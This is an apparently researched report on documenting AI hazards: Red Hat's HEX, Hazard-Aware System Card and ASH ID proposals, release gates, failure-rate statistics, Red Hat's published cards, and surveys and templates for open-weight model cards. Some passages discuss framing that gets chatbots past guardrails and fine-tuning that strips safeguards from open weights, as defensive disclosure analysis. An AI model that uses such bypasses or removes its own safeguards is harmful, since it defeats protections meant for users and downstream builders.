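No public body appears to have issued CFE numbers for AI hazards by late 2026, and HEX has not become a published standard. Red Hat also changed its plan for the numbers. *Blueprints of Trust* acknowledges that no central system exists and proposes that makers number their own hazards for now. It keeps HEX and proposes that a card's list of hazards refer to HEX entries, but it adds no detail about HEX's fields.

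By June 2026, Red Hat listed system cards for seven of its products. The card for Ask Red Hat includes a history of fixes with the company's own numbers, such as RHSECAI-2025-0006, but no CFE numbers or HEX statuses. The RHSECAI-2025-0006 entry reads "Upgrade Granite Guardian to 3.3 model", which identifies the guardrail Red Hat replaced but not the problem with the old version. HEX was meant to show whether a product was affected, but another company running the older guardrail couldn't tell that from this entry.

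Other organisations have built parts of the system separately. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, assigns its own numbers to its records, many of which describe ordinary software vulnerabilities that already have CVE numbers. FLARE-AI has a report type for hazards and can convert its reports for use with CVE, AVID and VEX.

The FLARE-AI paper by Longpre and colleagues cites Coordinated Flaw Disclosure but not Red Hat's proposal. Its sample report has an identifier, but for the report rather than the hazard. If fifty people report the same dangerous advice about pills, someone still has to recognise that the reports describe one hazard and give it one number, as Red Hat's committee would have done.

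The proposal most similar to HEX is AIVEX, by the security researcher Devashri Datta. SecurityWeek's *Meet AIVEX, a New Triage Model* explains it with two vulnerabilities. One is in an office analytics dashboard and scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The other is in the sensors of a delivery robot that works among the public and scores 5.2. Companies would normally fix the dashboard first, although the robot could kill someone. AIVEX adds the stage of the AI's life cycle and the safety setting to a VEX statement, so that a company can see this danger. Datta says the group behind CycloneDX, a standard format for bills of materials, is considering the idea.

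Like HEX, AIVEX has a life-cycle field, and it covers physical harm, which VEX doesn't. But an AIVEX record starts from a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit. The model that recommends a double dose does so without an attacker, so that hazard would have no AIVEX record.

Red Hat has also contributed to a draft for sharing lessons from AI security incidents and near misses. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, organisations would share these experiences confidentially and turn them into practical guidance. That might help makers avoid one another's mistakes, but a buyer couldn't use it to look up a particular product.

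HEX would probably have struggled even if a committee had backed it, because VEX itself is not yet used regularly everywhere. OpenSSF's *Signal in the Noise* (2026), which collects accounts from companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Red Hat, describes VEX adoption as "inconsistent and uncertain". A HEX record would take more work than a VEX record, since the maker would have to judge harm as well as check code.

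Sidhpurwala and colleagues anticipated part of this difficulty. They observe that encrypted websites became normal partly because Let's Encrypt gave away the necessary certificates and made them easy to install. Website owners could add encryption without changing what their sites did, but making a model safer may mean holding back some of its abilities, and companies racing to improve their models may not want to do that.

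A law could provide the central body that the industry hasn't created. An article carried by traeai reports that members of Congress Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer have introduced a bill that would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency, to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and keep a central database of them. If the bill passed, the agency would have to decide whether to list only unexpected failures.

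## The Hazard-Aware System Card

A company can list hazards in its own cards without waiting for a national database. In September 2025, five Red Hat employees proposed a format for this, the Hazard-Aware System Card (HASC), in *Blueprints of Trust*. The card lists an AI system's known hazards, the protections against each one, and the problems the maker has fixed. The maker updates the card as the system changes and publishes it in a form that software can read.

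### What buyers couldn't find in 2025

*Blueprints of Trust* points out that a buyer would struggle to compare the system cards available at the time, because each company chooses its own sections, measures and categories of risk. Most cards are also PDFs or web pages without a standard structure. A hospital that wants to rule out every chatbot lacking test results on medical advice has to open each card and look for the results, which may appear under a different heading in each one.

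The cards also contained very little history. Few recorded failures in use, and according to the Red Hat paper, none mentioned security or safety problems that the maker had fixed in the current release. Software companies routinely publish a list of changes and repaired vulnerabilities with each version. Without such a list, a buyer who sees no reported problems can't tell whether the product has had none or the maker has not disclosed them.

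Some of Anthropic's 2026 cards do a little better because they include changelogs. In the Claude Opus 4.8 card, the entry for 3 June only corrects a detail in the text, replacing a limit of a million tokens (small chunks of text) with an unlimited budget. The changelog in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more informative. It records that Anthropic's safeguards on the development of frontier language models now hand some requests to an Opus model, but the entry doesn't connect this change to a numbered hazard.

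Published cards also concentrated on the model and left out most of the software around it. This omission matters a lot for an assistant that answers questions from a company's own documents. If the document store doesn't check who is asking, the assistant might answer an employee's question about pay by quoting a colleague's salary. No test of the model would reveal this problem, because the model is working correctly. *Blueprints of Trust* argues that permissions on the document store often affect such an assistant's risk more than the choice of model does. A card that described the surrounding software would also help investigators trace the cause of an accident, such as a leak from stored copies of old answers, without wasting time on the model.

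The paper adds that makers reveal too little about training data for outsiders to check their claims. It also says companies document language models much better than other influential systems, such as those that rank adverts.

### The parts of the card

The proposal divides the essential information into a technical description, an analysis of hazards before release, and a record of later fixes. The table gives invented examples for a chatbot that answers health questions.

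| Part | What the maker records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System blueprint | The components and how data moves between them, exact model versions, a link to the AI bill of materials, where the data came from, and the system's intent and scope | Version 2.1 of a named model, connected to a store of medicine leaflets; gives general information and does not diagnose |
| Hazard log | Potential harms that the maker found through red teaming, ethical review or threat modelling (working out in advance how things could go wrong) | Recommends unsafe doses |
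| Hazard probability score | How likely the hazard is for a given input | 5% of questions about missed doses |
| Embedded guardrails | The technical and policy safeguards against each hazard in the log | A second model checks any answer that mentions a dose |
| Incident response and hazard remediation | The CVEs and numbered hazards that the maker fixed in the current version, or a link to a public list | A hazard number and a short description of the fix |

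Matching guardrails to hazards is more useful than describing safeguards in general, because a buyer can find the hazards in the log that have no guardrail and decide whether to add one.

The log is less well defined. *Blueprints of Trust* recommends that it contain only references to HEX records, but the HEX format is unfinished, so a company that adopted the card today would have to write its own entries and choose its own fields. Two companies' logs could then be as hard to compare as their old cards.

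Makers can also add optional parts, including the hosting platform, the software that runs the model, the design of any agents, and open-source components such as the database behind a document store. These are optional so that companies can start without giving away intellectual property and disclose more as the risks grow. But many of the parts that the paper criticises other cards for leaving out are optional here too. The blueprint has to include non-AI components, but only in a high-level overview.

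This choice limits the record of fixes, which should mention only issues in components that the card lists. If the maker of the workplace assistant left the document store off its card, the record would omit the salary leak. A better rule would require every card to list any component that handles users' data.

### Numbers that each company issues itself

Each hazard gets an AI Safety Hazard identifier, or ASH ID, made up of a prefix, the year of discovery and a running number. ASH-2025-0023 would be the 23rd hazard of 2025. No central body assigns the numbers, so each company would issue its own.

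Suppose a toymaker and a bank each find 23 hazards in 2025 and number them in order. Both will have an ASH-2025-0023, one about matches and the other about bad loan advice, and a program that searches for that number can't tell them apart. One hazard is just as likely to get two numbers. If two toymakers find the same fault in GPT-4o, they will probably number it differently, and a third toymaker who looks up one number will miss what the other company learned.

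*Blueprints of Trust* acknowledges that self-issued numbers are "not an ideal solution". It predicts confusion, overlapping numbers and misinformation about what a hazard is, which components it affects and how to fix it. The paper still argues that they are better than having no numbers, and it urges public AI forums to set up central management.

Putting the company's name in the prefix would stop two hazards from sharing a number. Red Hat does roughly this for its own products, using numbers that start with RHSECAI. One hazard could still get several numbers, which the central committee in Red Hat's 2024 proposal was meant to prevent.

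A company that issues its own hazard numbers also decides which reports count as hazards. Red Hat's 2024 proposal let a reporter take a rejected report to a panel, but the 2025 proposal describes no way to appeal. If the toymaker decides that a complaint about its bear isn't a hazard, the complaint gets no number and buyers never see it in the card.

### How a software build produces the card

Keeping such a card up to date by hand would be tedious, so the authors want software to write as much of it as possible. Software companies already use an automated process called a build pipeline, which assembles a product from its parts, tests it and prepares it for release. The card would come out of the same process, in four steps:

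1. Each stage of the build passes on facts it already has. The register of models supplies version numbers and test results, configuration files supply the hosting and guardrail settings, data catalogues supply the origins of the training data, and the issue tracker supplies the hazards.
2. A program gathers these facts and checks them against a schema, which is a fixed description of the fields a card must have and the kind of information that belongs in each one.
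3. The maker signs the card digitally and gives it the same version label as the product.
4. The program turns the card into a web page for people and a data file for other software.

The program can also produce two editions, one for the public and a fuller one for the maker's own staff. Red Hat offers proof-of-concept code and a sample schema in a public repository. In the proof of concept, each stage of the build writes a small text file, and a script combines the files with a template to make a web page.

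Once software can read the card, a company could set up a "release gate", a rule that stops a new version from going live if something in the card is wrong. *Blueprints of Trust* suggests blocking a release if the card has no security contact, if a hazard has no mitigation status, or if the guardrail's version number is lower than in the previous release. The last check would catch a mistake that is easy to make. An engineer might package an older guardrail with a new version of the chatbot, bringing back a hazard that had already been fixed.

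Customers could apply their own rules, as in the 2024 proposal, and a hospital's purchasing software could show staff the cards of several chatbots side by side. AI agents could also fetch a system's card and check it before deciding whether to use the system.

A release gate is good at finding missing or outdated information but can't verify whether the information is true. A maker could enter "no fix planned" as the mitigation status and satisfy a rule that only requires the field to be filled in. The digital signature proves who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but a signed card can still contain a wrong failure rate. To check that rate, a buyer would need test results from somebody other than the maker.

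### A health assistant goes from version 1.2 to version 1.3

*Blueprints of Trust* works through a fictional example. A public chatbot called AI Health Assistant has version 1.2 of its card, dated 15 June 2025, when the company's monitoring detects a spike in complaints and downvotes. Reviewers find that users can get plausible but dangerously wrong medical advice if they frame a question in a particular way.

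The safety team classifies this as a new variant of a known hazard and numbers it ASH-2025-0142. Engineers then make the guardrail that checks medical questions more sensitive to this kind of framing. They also add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions included with every conversation, telling the chatbot to defer to a human medical professional when the subject comes up.

After testing and releasing the fix, the company publishes version 1.3 of the card on 23 July. The changelog gives the hazard's number and lists three changes to the card: a new entry in the hazard log, a revised description of the guardrail, and the new instruction in the system blueprint. A pharmacy that had linked to the assistant from its website would learn that some answers its customers received before 23 July might have been dangerous. It would also know which protection to ask about if the complaints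 started again.

But the pharmacy might want to warn those customers, and the changelog is little help. It has no date for the first complaint and no estimate of how many people received bad advice. It links to an incident report that only the company's staff can open. It also labels the fix "minor", like an earlier change that made the chatbot faster, so anyone who reads only about major changes would miss it.

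The example also omits a probability score, both before and after the fix, so customers learn that the guardrail is stronger but not how often the chatbot still fails.

### What the probability score leaves out

The score is the probability that the hazard occurs given an input. A company could calculate it for one kind of question or for all the questions its users ask, and the two results can be very different.

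Suppose 2% of the questions to a health assistant are risky, and the assistant gives hazardous answers to 5% of those and 0.01% of the rest. In a million questions, the 20,000 risky ones lead to 1,000 hazardous answers, and the other 980,000 lead to 98. The total is about 1,100 per million, or 0.11%.

If engineers cut the failure rate on risky questions from 5% to 0.5%, those questions produce 100 hazardous answers, and the total falls to about 200. Roughly half of these come from ordinary questions, so eliminating every failure on risky questions would remove only about 100 more.

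The total depends heavily on who is asking. The next table keeps the assistant the same and changes only the share of risky questions.

| Share of questions that are risky | Hazardous answers per million before the fix | Hazardous answers per million after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 150 | 105 |
| 2% | 1,098 | 198 |
| 20% | 10,080 | 1,080 |

A maker that tested on the first mix of users could publish a failure rate of 0.015%, while a clinic with the last mix would see a rate 67 times higher. The mix can also change within a single product. If users tell each other how to get past the safeguards, as they might have done before the spike in complaints about the fictional chatbot, the proportion of risky questions can jump in a few days while the published rate stays the same.

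A maker can avoid this problem by publishing a separate rate for each kind of question, here 5% and 0.01%. Buyers can then apply the rates to their own users, much as a platform that knows a classifier's error rates can work out how many of its alarms will be false.

Low scores also take many tests to establish. Suppose testers ask 3,000 risky questions after a fix and see no failures. Reporting 0% in the card would overstate this result, because a true rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 hazardous answers per million risky questions, would still produce no failures about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% with the same confidence would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

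Testing on typical questions is even less revealing. A random sample of 3,000 questions from the first example would contain only about 60 risky ones. After the fix, testers would have a better than even chance of finding no hazardous answers, although the assistant still gives about 200 per million questions. The card should therefore include the score, the number of tests, and how the testers chose the questions.

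The score also leaves out severity because, according to *Blueprints of Trust*, the impact of a hazard depends on where and how people use the system. That is a good reason to omit severity from a card for a bare model, which could be used in a hospital or a video game. The reason is weaker for a HASC, which describes a complete system with a stated purpose. The maker of a health chatbot, for example, knows that people will ask it about their health.

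Suppose the chatbot recommends a useless vitamin in 1% of answers about tiredness and tells people to stop taking insulin in 0.01% of answers about diabetes. If we ranked these errors by probability alone, the vitamin recommendation would count as a hundred times more important than the insulin advice.

*SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on hazard analysis, uses the method in the car safety standard ISO 26262. Engineers rate each hazard's exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises), severity, and controllability (how easily the people involved could avoid the harm). These ratings determine how strict the safety requirements should be. Controllability would be a useful addition to hazard ratings for chatbots. Most people would notice the error if a chatbot told them to take 400 tablets, but they might well follow advice to take two when the correct dose is one.

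*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) shows what a fuller log entry could contain. Its sample entries have fields for the event that triggers the hazard, the users involved and the potential effects. One entry describes an invalid number reaching the speed limit setting in a self-driving car's planning software. Each hazard also has a risk index, which helps engineers decide what to control first, and a list of actions that would lower the risk. A HASC with these fields would give a buyer a much better idea of which hazards to worry about.

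### A finding about Claude Opus 5.5 as a log entry

A frontier laboratory could fill in part of a hazard log from tests it already runs. In the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports that the model did worse than Opus 5 in longer conversations about tracking and surveillance. As an entry in a hazard log, that finding would look like this:

| Field | What the executive summary provides |
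|---|---|
| Identifier | Empty |
| System and version | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Description | Responds harmfully to requests about tracking and surveillance more often than Opus 5 did |
| How Anthropic found it | Tests before release, using conversations with several turns |
| Probability score | Empty; the summary gives only the direction of the change |
| Guardrail for this hazard | Empty |
| Fix, and the version that contains it | Empty |

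The filled fields tell a buyer that the problem exists. The empty ones are those that a company would need in order to act.

Some of the gaps would be easy to close. Anthropic has published a failure rate of 4.36% for single messages that could reinforce an eating disorder, and that figure belongs in the probability field. Closing other gaps would require new practices. Anthropic would have to give the surveillance problem an identifying number, track it across models, and update the Opus 5.5 card when it had a fix. At present, a reader has to work out from the next model's card whether a better result refers to the same problem.

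### Secrecy, misuse and upkeep

*Blueprints of Trust* anticipates three objections from companies. One is that a detailed card would help competitors. The authors reply that secrecy about basic designs protects very little, because anyone can download capable models from sites such as Hugging Face, and even OpenAI has released some openly. They argue that a company's advantage now depends on how well it applies and refines a model and on whether customers trust it. They accept that a unique dataset deserves protection, but think companies treat far too much as secret when most training data comes from public sources.

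This is a decent answer for designs, but it doesn't help much with a list of failures. A company that tests thoroughly might publish 40 hazards while a careless competitor publishes two, and a buyer could easily conclude that the competitor's product is safer. Under the proposal, companies could increase their disclosure in stages, which reduces the initial burden but still leaves the most open company looking worst. Large customers could fix this by demanding the same log, including the number of tests, from every supplier.

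A second objection is that a card full of hazards would help attackers. The paper responds by pointing to open-source software. Critics once warned that publishing code would help attackers, but it also let many more people find flaws and sped up repairs. The paper recommends that a company publish its design, its test methods and a general description of each hazard, but share the prompts that beat its safeguards, its filter settings and any bypass instructions only through trusted channels.

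The rule is sensible, but harder to follow than it looks. The health-assistant example breaks it slightly, because the hazard's title in the changelog names the kind of framing that got past the safeguards. The paper also lists guardrail thresholds among the details that the build should put in the card, but filter thresholds among the things to keep private. A company could resolve this by keeping the thresholds in its internal edition.

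The comparison with software is also imperfect because a fix for a chatbot often only makes failure rarer, whereas a published description of a software bug is usually harmless to users who have installed the patch. If a fix cuts a bypass's success rate from 5% to 0.5%, someone who tries it 200 times still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Companies should therefore keep the details of a bypass private for longer than those of an ordinary software bug.

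The paper also raises the possibility that people will treat a documented hazard as evidence of negligence, but its reply deals only with attackers. The worry is serious because a hazard log would help show when the company learned of a danger, which could support an injured customer's claim against it.

The remaining objection is that engineers would see the card as extra work that slows them down, especially when they aren't sure that a fix has worked. The proposal relies on automation to address this, which should work well for version numbers, test scores and lists of components, since a build pipeline already has them. But no pipeline can decide whether a strange answer counts as a hazard, describe it without revealing the bypass, or judge whether a fix is good enough. These parts of a hazard log take the most work, and the proposal does not estimate how long they would take.

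### How the card fits with ISO/IEC 42001

Companies that follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, may already do some of this work. The standard sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies and procedures for developing, providing or using AI responsibly. A HASC describes a single product, so a company with ten chatbots would have ten cards but one management system.

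*Blueprints of Trust* matches parts of the card to clauses of the standard. The section on limitations and biases would inform the required assessment of a system's impact. ASH IDs and the record of fixes would support the requirements on treating risks, correcting problems and communicating incidents. The card's version history would count toward the documentation the standard requires throughout. An auditor could use the cards as evidence that the company follows its own procedures.

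The match is plausible, but it is the paper's own interpretation, and the paper doesn't report an audit in which anyone used a HASC this way. A buyer would still need the card even if the company held a certificate, because the certificate would show that the company has a procedure for handling hazards, but not that its health chatbot has a problem with missed doses.

### What Red Hat's own cards contain

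Red Hat is the obvious company to try the format first. It introduced its system cards with a promise of open documentation that would include a changelog of security and safety fixes and let readers compare competing systems side by side. Three of its seven cards, published after *Blueprints of Trust*, follow the proposal to very different degrees.

| Part of a HASC | Ask Red Hat (January 2026) | OpenShift Lightspeed (November 2025) | RHEL command-line assistant (March 2026) |
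|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One named model | Customer chooses the provider | One named model |
| Guardrails | One named guardrail model | Limits on access and use, but no named guardrail model | None listed |
| Log of open hazards | No | No | No |
| Probability scores | No | No | No |
| Record of fixes | Yes, with Red Hat's own numbers | Link to general security advisories | No |
| ASH IDs | No | No | No |

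The card for the Ask Red Hat chatbot comes closest. Red Hat names the model, the guardrail, the hosting platform and the main software components, and prints the full system prompt. A customer can check, for example, that the chatbot is told to decline requests for computer code. Many larger companies disclose less about the parts around a model.

The card's record of fixes is much thinner than the proposal calls for. Its entries are numbered RHSECAI-2025-0001 to RHSECAI-2025-0006, but 0004 is missing without explanation. Red Hat may have withdrawn that report, not yet fixed the problem, or made a mistake. The first entry, from April 2025, describes adding a way to detect and refuse harmful questions. This suggests that the chatbot once answered some of them, but the entry doesn't specify which ones or how often. Another entry covers "various publicly disclosed CVEs" without giving their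 numbers, so a customer's scanner couldn't match them to anything.

OpenShift Lightspeed helps administrators run Red Hat's platform for business software. Its card follows the 2024 proposal and has no list of hazards. Customers can connect the assistant to models from OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure service or IBM's watsonx, or run a model themselves, and Red Hat refers them to each provider's model card. A proper hazard log would be difficult to write because each model could fail in different ways. The card does describe one useful protection, which prevents the assistant from changing anything or reading sensitive items such as stored passwords when it looks up information about a customer's systems.

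The third card covers a command-line assistant for Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), the company's operating system. The assistant runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Red Hat writes that it tested the code for security before release, but the card doesn't include any results, hazards or fixes.

Red Hat had at least one fix to report. *RHSA-2025:16345* (2025), a security advisory from September of that year, announced a repair to the same assistant. Weak access controls on the assistant's history feature had allowed a local user to manipulate privileges. Red Hat rated the security impact as moderate and gave the vulnerability a CVE number. The card came out more than five months later, but it doesn't list the vulnerability or link to the advisory. A build that drew on Red Hat's security records, as the proposal recommends, could have added the vulnerability automatically.

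Red Hat describes its cards as an "at-a-glance companion" to its security documentation and promises links to fixes only "where applicable". It also warns that some cards may require a login or a subscription, which would keep people who are still deciding whether to buy from reading them.

The dates on the cards suggest that people still do much of the work of producing them. Red Hat created the OpenShift Lightspeed card on 18 September 2025 and published it 48 days later. It published the command-line assistant's card 22 days after creating it. A card generated automatically by a software build could have appeared on the day of the release.

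As of late 2026, no other company appears to have published a Hazard-Aware System Card or issued an ASH ID. Samadi cites the idea only as a proposal. Red Hat designed the format, has years of experience publishing vulnerabilities, and mostly uses these assistants to look up technical documentation, so it has less to fear from a hazard log than most companies. Since Red Hat still hasn't included one in any of these three cards, a company with a riskier product is unlikely to publish one voluntarily.

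## Open-weight models, a survey of 500 cards and a proposed safety card

A hazard log is most useful when the maker can still fix the product. The company behind the fictional AI Health Assistant updated it on its own computers, so every user got the fix at once. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that, because people download the weights, run them on their own machines and can keep an old version for as long as they like. The developer also can't see what users ask the model or switch off a copy that someone is misusing.

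People can also remove a guardrail that came with the model as a separate program, or fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) until it stops refusing harmful requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading internationally and irreversibly once a developer releases the weights.

Developers are trying to make models harder to tamper with. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models as an attacker might and reported that the models still did not reach OpenAI's high capability thresholds. But other researchers have disabled safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples, and nobody knows how well the newer protections work against real attackers. The card is therefore one of the few ways a developer can influence what happens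 to a model after release, if the card stays with the model.

### What happens to a card when someone modifies the model

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and drew family trees linking each modified model to its parent. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants.

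When both parent and child had a card, the child's card was about half as long on average. About 30% of modified models had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated", which suggests that the fine-tuning software wrote at least part of the text.

A shorter card isn't necessarily worse, since it may link to the parent model's card, but the parent's test results may no longer apply after fine-tuning. Suppose a developer finds that its chat model refuses 98% of children's questions about lighting fires, and a hobbyist then fine-tunes the model to be less preachy. A toymaker who downloads the hobbyist's version may find a page of training settings and no refusal rate. If the hobbyist copied the original card, the toymaker would see the 98% figure, which could be more misleading than no figure.

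### What the 500 cards contained

Chae and colleagues examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| Item | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

An acceptable use policy lists what people must not do with a model, such as committing fraud. The 21.2% figure leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, because their cards and licences don't mention the usage policy on Alibaba's website. Counting them would almost double it. Leaving them out makes sense if the aim is to measure what a downstream developer would learn from the documents that come with the model.

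Chae and colleagues measured how much the cards said about safety by searching for keywords in 12 categories of risk, based on a list from the US government's standards agency. The most common categories were information security, with matches for 288 models, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, with 256.

About half the cards match the keywords for weapons, but a match doesn't show that a card discusses weapons. The keywords include any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's "coding capabilities" counts. The same phrase also counts toward information security. "Synthetic" is a keyword for obscene and abusive content, although in a model card it usually describes training data that another model wrote. The search can also miss good evidence, such as the sentence "The model refused 95% of jailbreak attempts", which contains none of the keywords.

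The paper describes no separate test for safety-specific fields, so the 75.2% probably comes from the same search. If so, the remaining quarter is more informative, because a card with no matches on such a broad list is unlikely to contain much about safety. A match shows only that a word is present, whether the card reports a measured failure rate or just warns that the model may be biased. Chae and colleagues found many general warnings that weren't supported by any test.

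The number of keywords depended mostly on who made the model. Cards from Meta and Google tended to have many, and Qwen's had few. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation, so a developer can't assume a popular model has a thorough card.

Earlier evidence on whether popular models have better cards is mixed. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 cards that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Cards for the 100 most-downloaded models averaged 521 words, against 191 for all cards, and 39% had a limitations section, against 17.4% of all cards. But Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, found no significant difference between cards for the top 100 models and the next 270. Popular models may have better cards than obscure ones even if downloads are a poor guide to card quality within the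 top few hundred. Chae and colleagues looked only at the top 500, and their noisy keyword count would also make a weak relationship hard to detect.

### Grading what the cards say

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed 100 Hugging Face cards and graded each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, which avoided some of the problems with keywords. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and test scores. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, but often only superficially.

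The cards were also hard to compare because they used 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of these. Mamirov and colleagues propose a common set of 20 to 30 essential fields in a form that software can read.

They also scored 50 models, both open and closed, by having three language models search public documents and vote on how completely the documents covered each topic. Safety evaluation and critical risks made up 45% of the score. The 50 models lost the most points on deception, a combined 148 of a possible 200. They lost 124 of 200 on invented facts and 116 of 200 on child safety.

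A company's rank depends heavily on the choice of topics and their weights. xAI was among the best in the Atlas, at about 80%, but near the bottom of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers a wider range of subjects. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, attacks and dangerous knowledge, topics that carry a lot of weight in the Atlas.

*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrower audit, on a question that is easier to answer reliably. The team looked for public cards for 14 widely used image and video generators and checked whether they reported any evaluation of child sexual abuse material. Nine of the generators had a card. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2, both closed models, covered the subject. The card for DALL-E 3 covered explicit content but not children. Midjourney,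 Grok Imagine, Runway's Gen 4.5, Pika and Luma had no card.

Kale and colleagues caution that a model's developer may have safeguards it hasn't documented. Missing documentation is still worrying for downloadable generators such as SDXL, because offenders make most AI-generated abuse material with open models. Someone who wants to build a children's drawing app on SDXL can't learn from its card whether anyone tested the model for this danger.

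### What happened when researchers improved the cards

Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. A Hugging Face employee wrote the cards, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team then compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of similar models whose cards it had not changed.

Weekly downloads rose by 29% in one batch, of 16 models, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, almost exactly as much as in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This isn't very convincing, because the team uploaded the batches only a week apart, so the holiday fell within the three weeks after each upload, and the comparison group's downloads were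 measured over the same holiday.

Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that the cards made anyone safer. A good card could reduce downloads if a hospital read it and decided that the model was unsuitable.

Bhat and colleagues tried to help people write better cards. They first rated 132 documents and found that fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem. They then built DocML, a tool that displays the sections of a model card beside a data scientist's code, explains what belongs in each and warns about any left empty.

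Sixteen people completed two short tasks, eight of them with DocML. Three of those eight added something about ethics, for example that the model used data on race, and none of the other eight did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the DocML group one time in ten.

The researchers also planted three errors in each person's card. The eight people with DocML corrected nine of the 24 errors in their cards, and the eight without it corrected ten of 24. Prompts may therefore get people to write about a neglected subject without making the rest of the card more accurate.

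### The proposed safety card, field by field

Chae and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to publish a separate safety card. Their template has nine numbered parts, starting with a statement that the card describes the model at release and doesn't guarantee safe use. The table shows the other eight, with invented entries for a small storytelling model that a toymaker might download.

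| Part of the safety card | What the developer records | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and setting | Type and size of model, training compute, access to tools, intended and discouraged uses, whether others can modify it | Chat model without tools; tells stories to children aged 6 to 10; anyone can modify it |
| Heritage | The base model and its version, any merging with other models, and every model whose output shaped this one | Fine-tuned from version 2 of a named open model; a closed model wrote 80% of the practice conversations |
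| Safety training | Each stage of training, whether people or an AI gave the feedback, how much of it people checked, and any red teaming | The closed model scored the answers; people checked 5% of the scores |
| Observed behaviour | Responses to realistic misuse, with the size and date of the test and who graded it | Refused 95% of 400 direct requests for dangerous instructions, but 70% of 400 requests framed as a story |
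| Benchmarks (optional) | Scores on standard safety tests | None |
| Limitations and gaps | Known failures and anything the developer didn't test | Not tested in languages other than English |
| Notice to people who modify it | Which results still apply after a change | Repeat the safety tests after any fine-tuning |
| Related documents | The use policy, licence and technical report, and whether they agree with one another | Links to each, and a contact for safety concerns |

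The heritage part covers copied weights and other ways an older model can influence a new one. A developer can train the new model on the older model's answers, train it to imitate the older model's preferences, or use the older model to score its attempts. In each case, some of the older model's behaviors may carry over, including its weaknesses. The template has fields for the older model's name, how it influenced the new one, and what it influenced, such as reasoning, style or refusals.

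In the part on safety training, the developer names any AI that provided feedback and reports how much of that feedback people verified. In the example, people checked only 5% of the scores, so the developer might not have noticed if the closed model had wrongly scored stories about playing with matches as acceptable.

The part on behaviour separates direct requests from reworded ones, role-play, gradual escalation over several messages, and jailbreaks. This would be very useful to the toymaker, because a child who talks to a storytelling bear is likely to ask for a story, and the invented model's failure rate rises from 5% to 30% when requests are framed that way.

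There are also checklists for medical advice, legal and financial advice, self-harm and child safety. These are weaker because many items are just tick boxes, such as "Refuses suicide method requests". A model that refuses 99% of such requests and one that refuses 80% could both get a tick. A column for the failure rate and the number of tests would fix this.

In one group of fields, which applies especially to open weights, the developer states whether testers removed the safeguards by fine-tuning, how much effort it took and which method worked best. Knowing the effort helps downstream developers, but naming the best method could help an attacker, and the original developer can't patch the copies people already have. Kale and colleagues similarly warn that disclosure about child safety can help offenders find the models with the weakest protection. The card could give the effort required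 and leave out the method.

### Why origin comes before benchmark scores

Chae and colleagues strongly recommend the parts on heritage and safety training but make benchmark scores optional. They argue that nobody can fully understand a model's safety without knowing which other systems shaped it. A benchmark covers only the questions its designers thought of, while a model's history can suggest what else to test. If the closed model in the example has a known weakness involving dangerous instructions in fairy tales, the toymaker should look for it in the new model too.

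Information about a model's origin also stays accurate for longer than a score does. If someone fine-tunes the storytelling model, its refusal rate may change, but it will still have been trained on conversations that the closed model generated.

However, a buyer can't tell how safe a model is from its origin, because two models with the same parent can behave very differently after fine-tuning. A toymaker choosing between them needs failure rates from the same test, and a standard benchmark is the easiest way to get these. The section on observed behaviour only partly meets this need, because each developer can choose its own questions.

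Developers may also be reluctant to answer. Some AI companies' terms forbid customers from using a model's answers to train a competing one, so an honest heritage section could reveal that a developer broke those terms. Other developers may not know which models contributed to their training data, since a dataset from the internet can include text from many unnamed models. On the template, developers can answer "unknown" when asked whether they used synthetic data, and there is a space to explain the uncertainty.

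### Use policies and licences

A card can warn a toymaker that a model is unsuitable for children but can't forbid its use in a toy. Chae and colleagues therefore propose three documents that refer to one another: a card that gives the facts, a use policy that sets the rules and a licence that makes the rules legally binding.

At present, a model's licence and its usage policy often conflict. Apache 2.0, the most common licence in the survey, was written for software and lets people use the work for any purpose. Most Qwen models have this licence, but Alibaba's separate policy prohibits certain uses. Someone who breaks the policy can point out that the licence allows what they did. They may also never have seen the policy, and American courts are often unwilling to enforce terms that a website merely links to.

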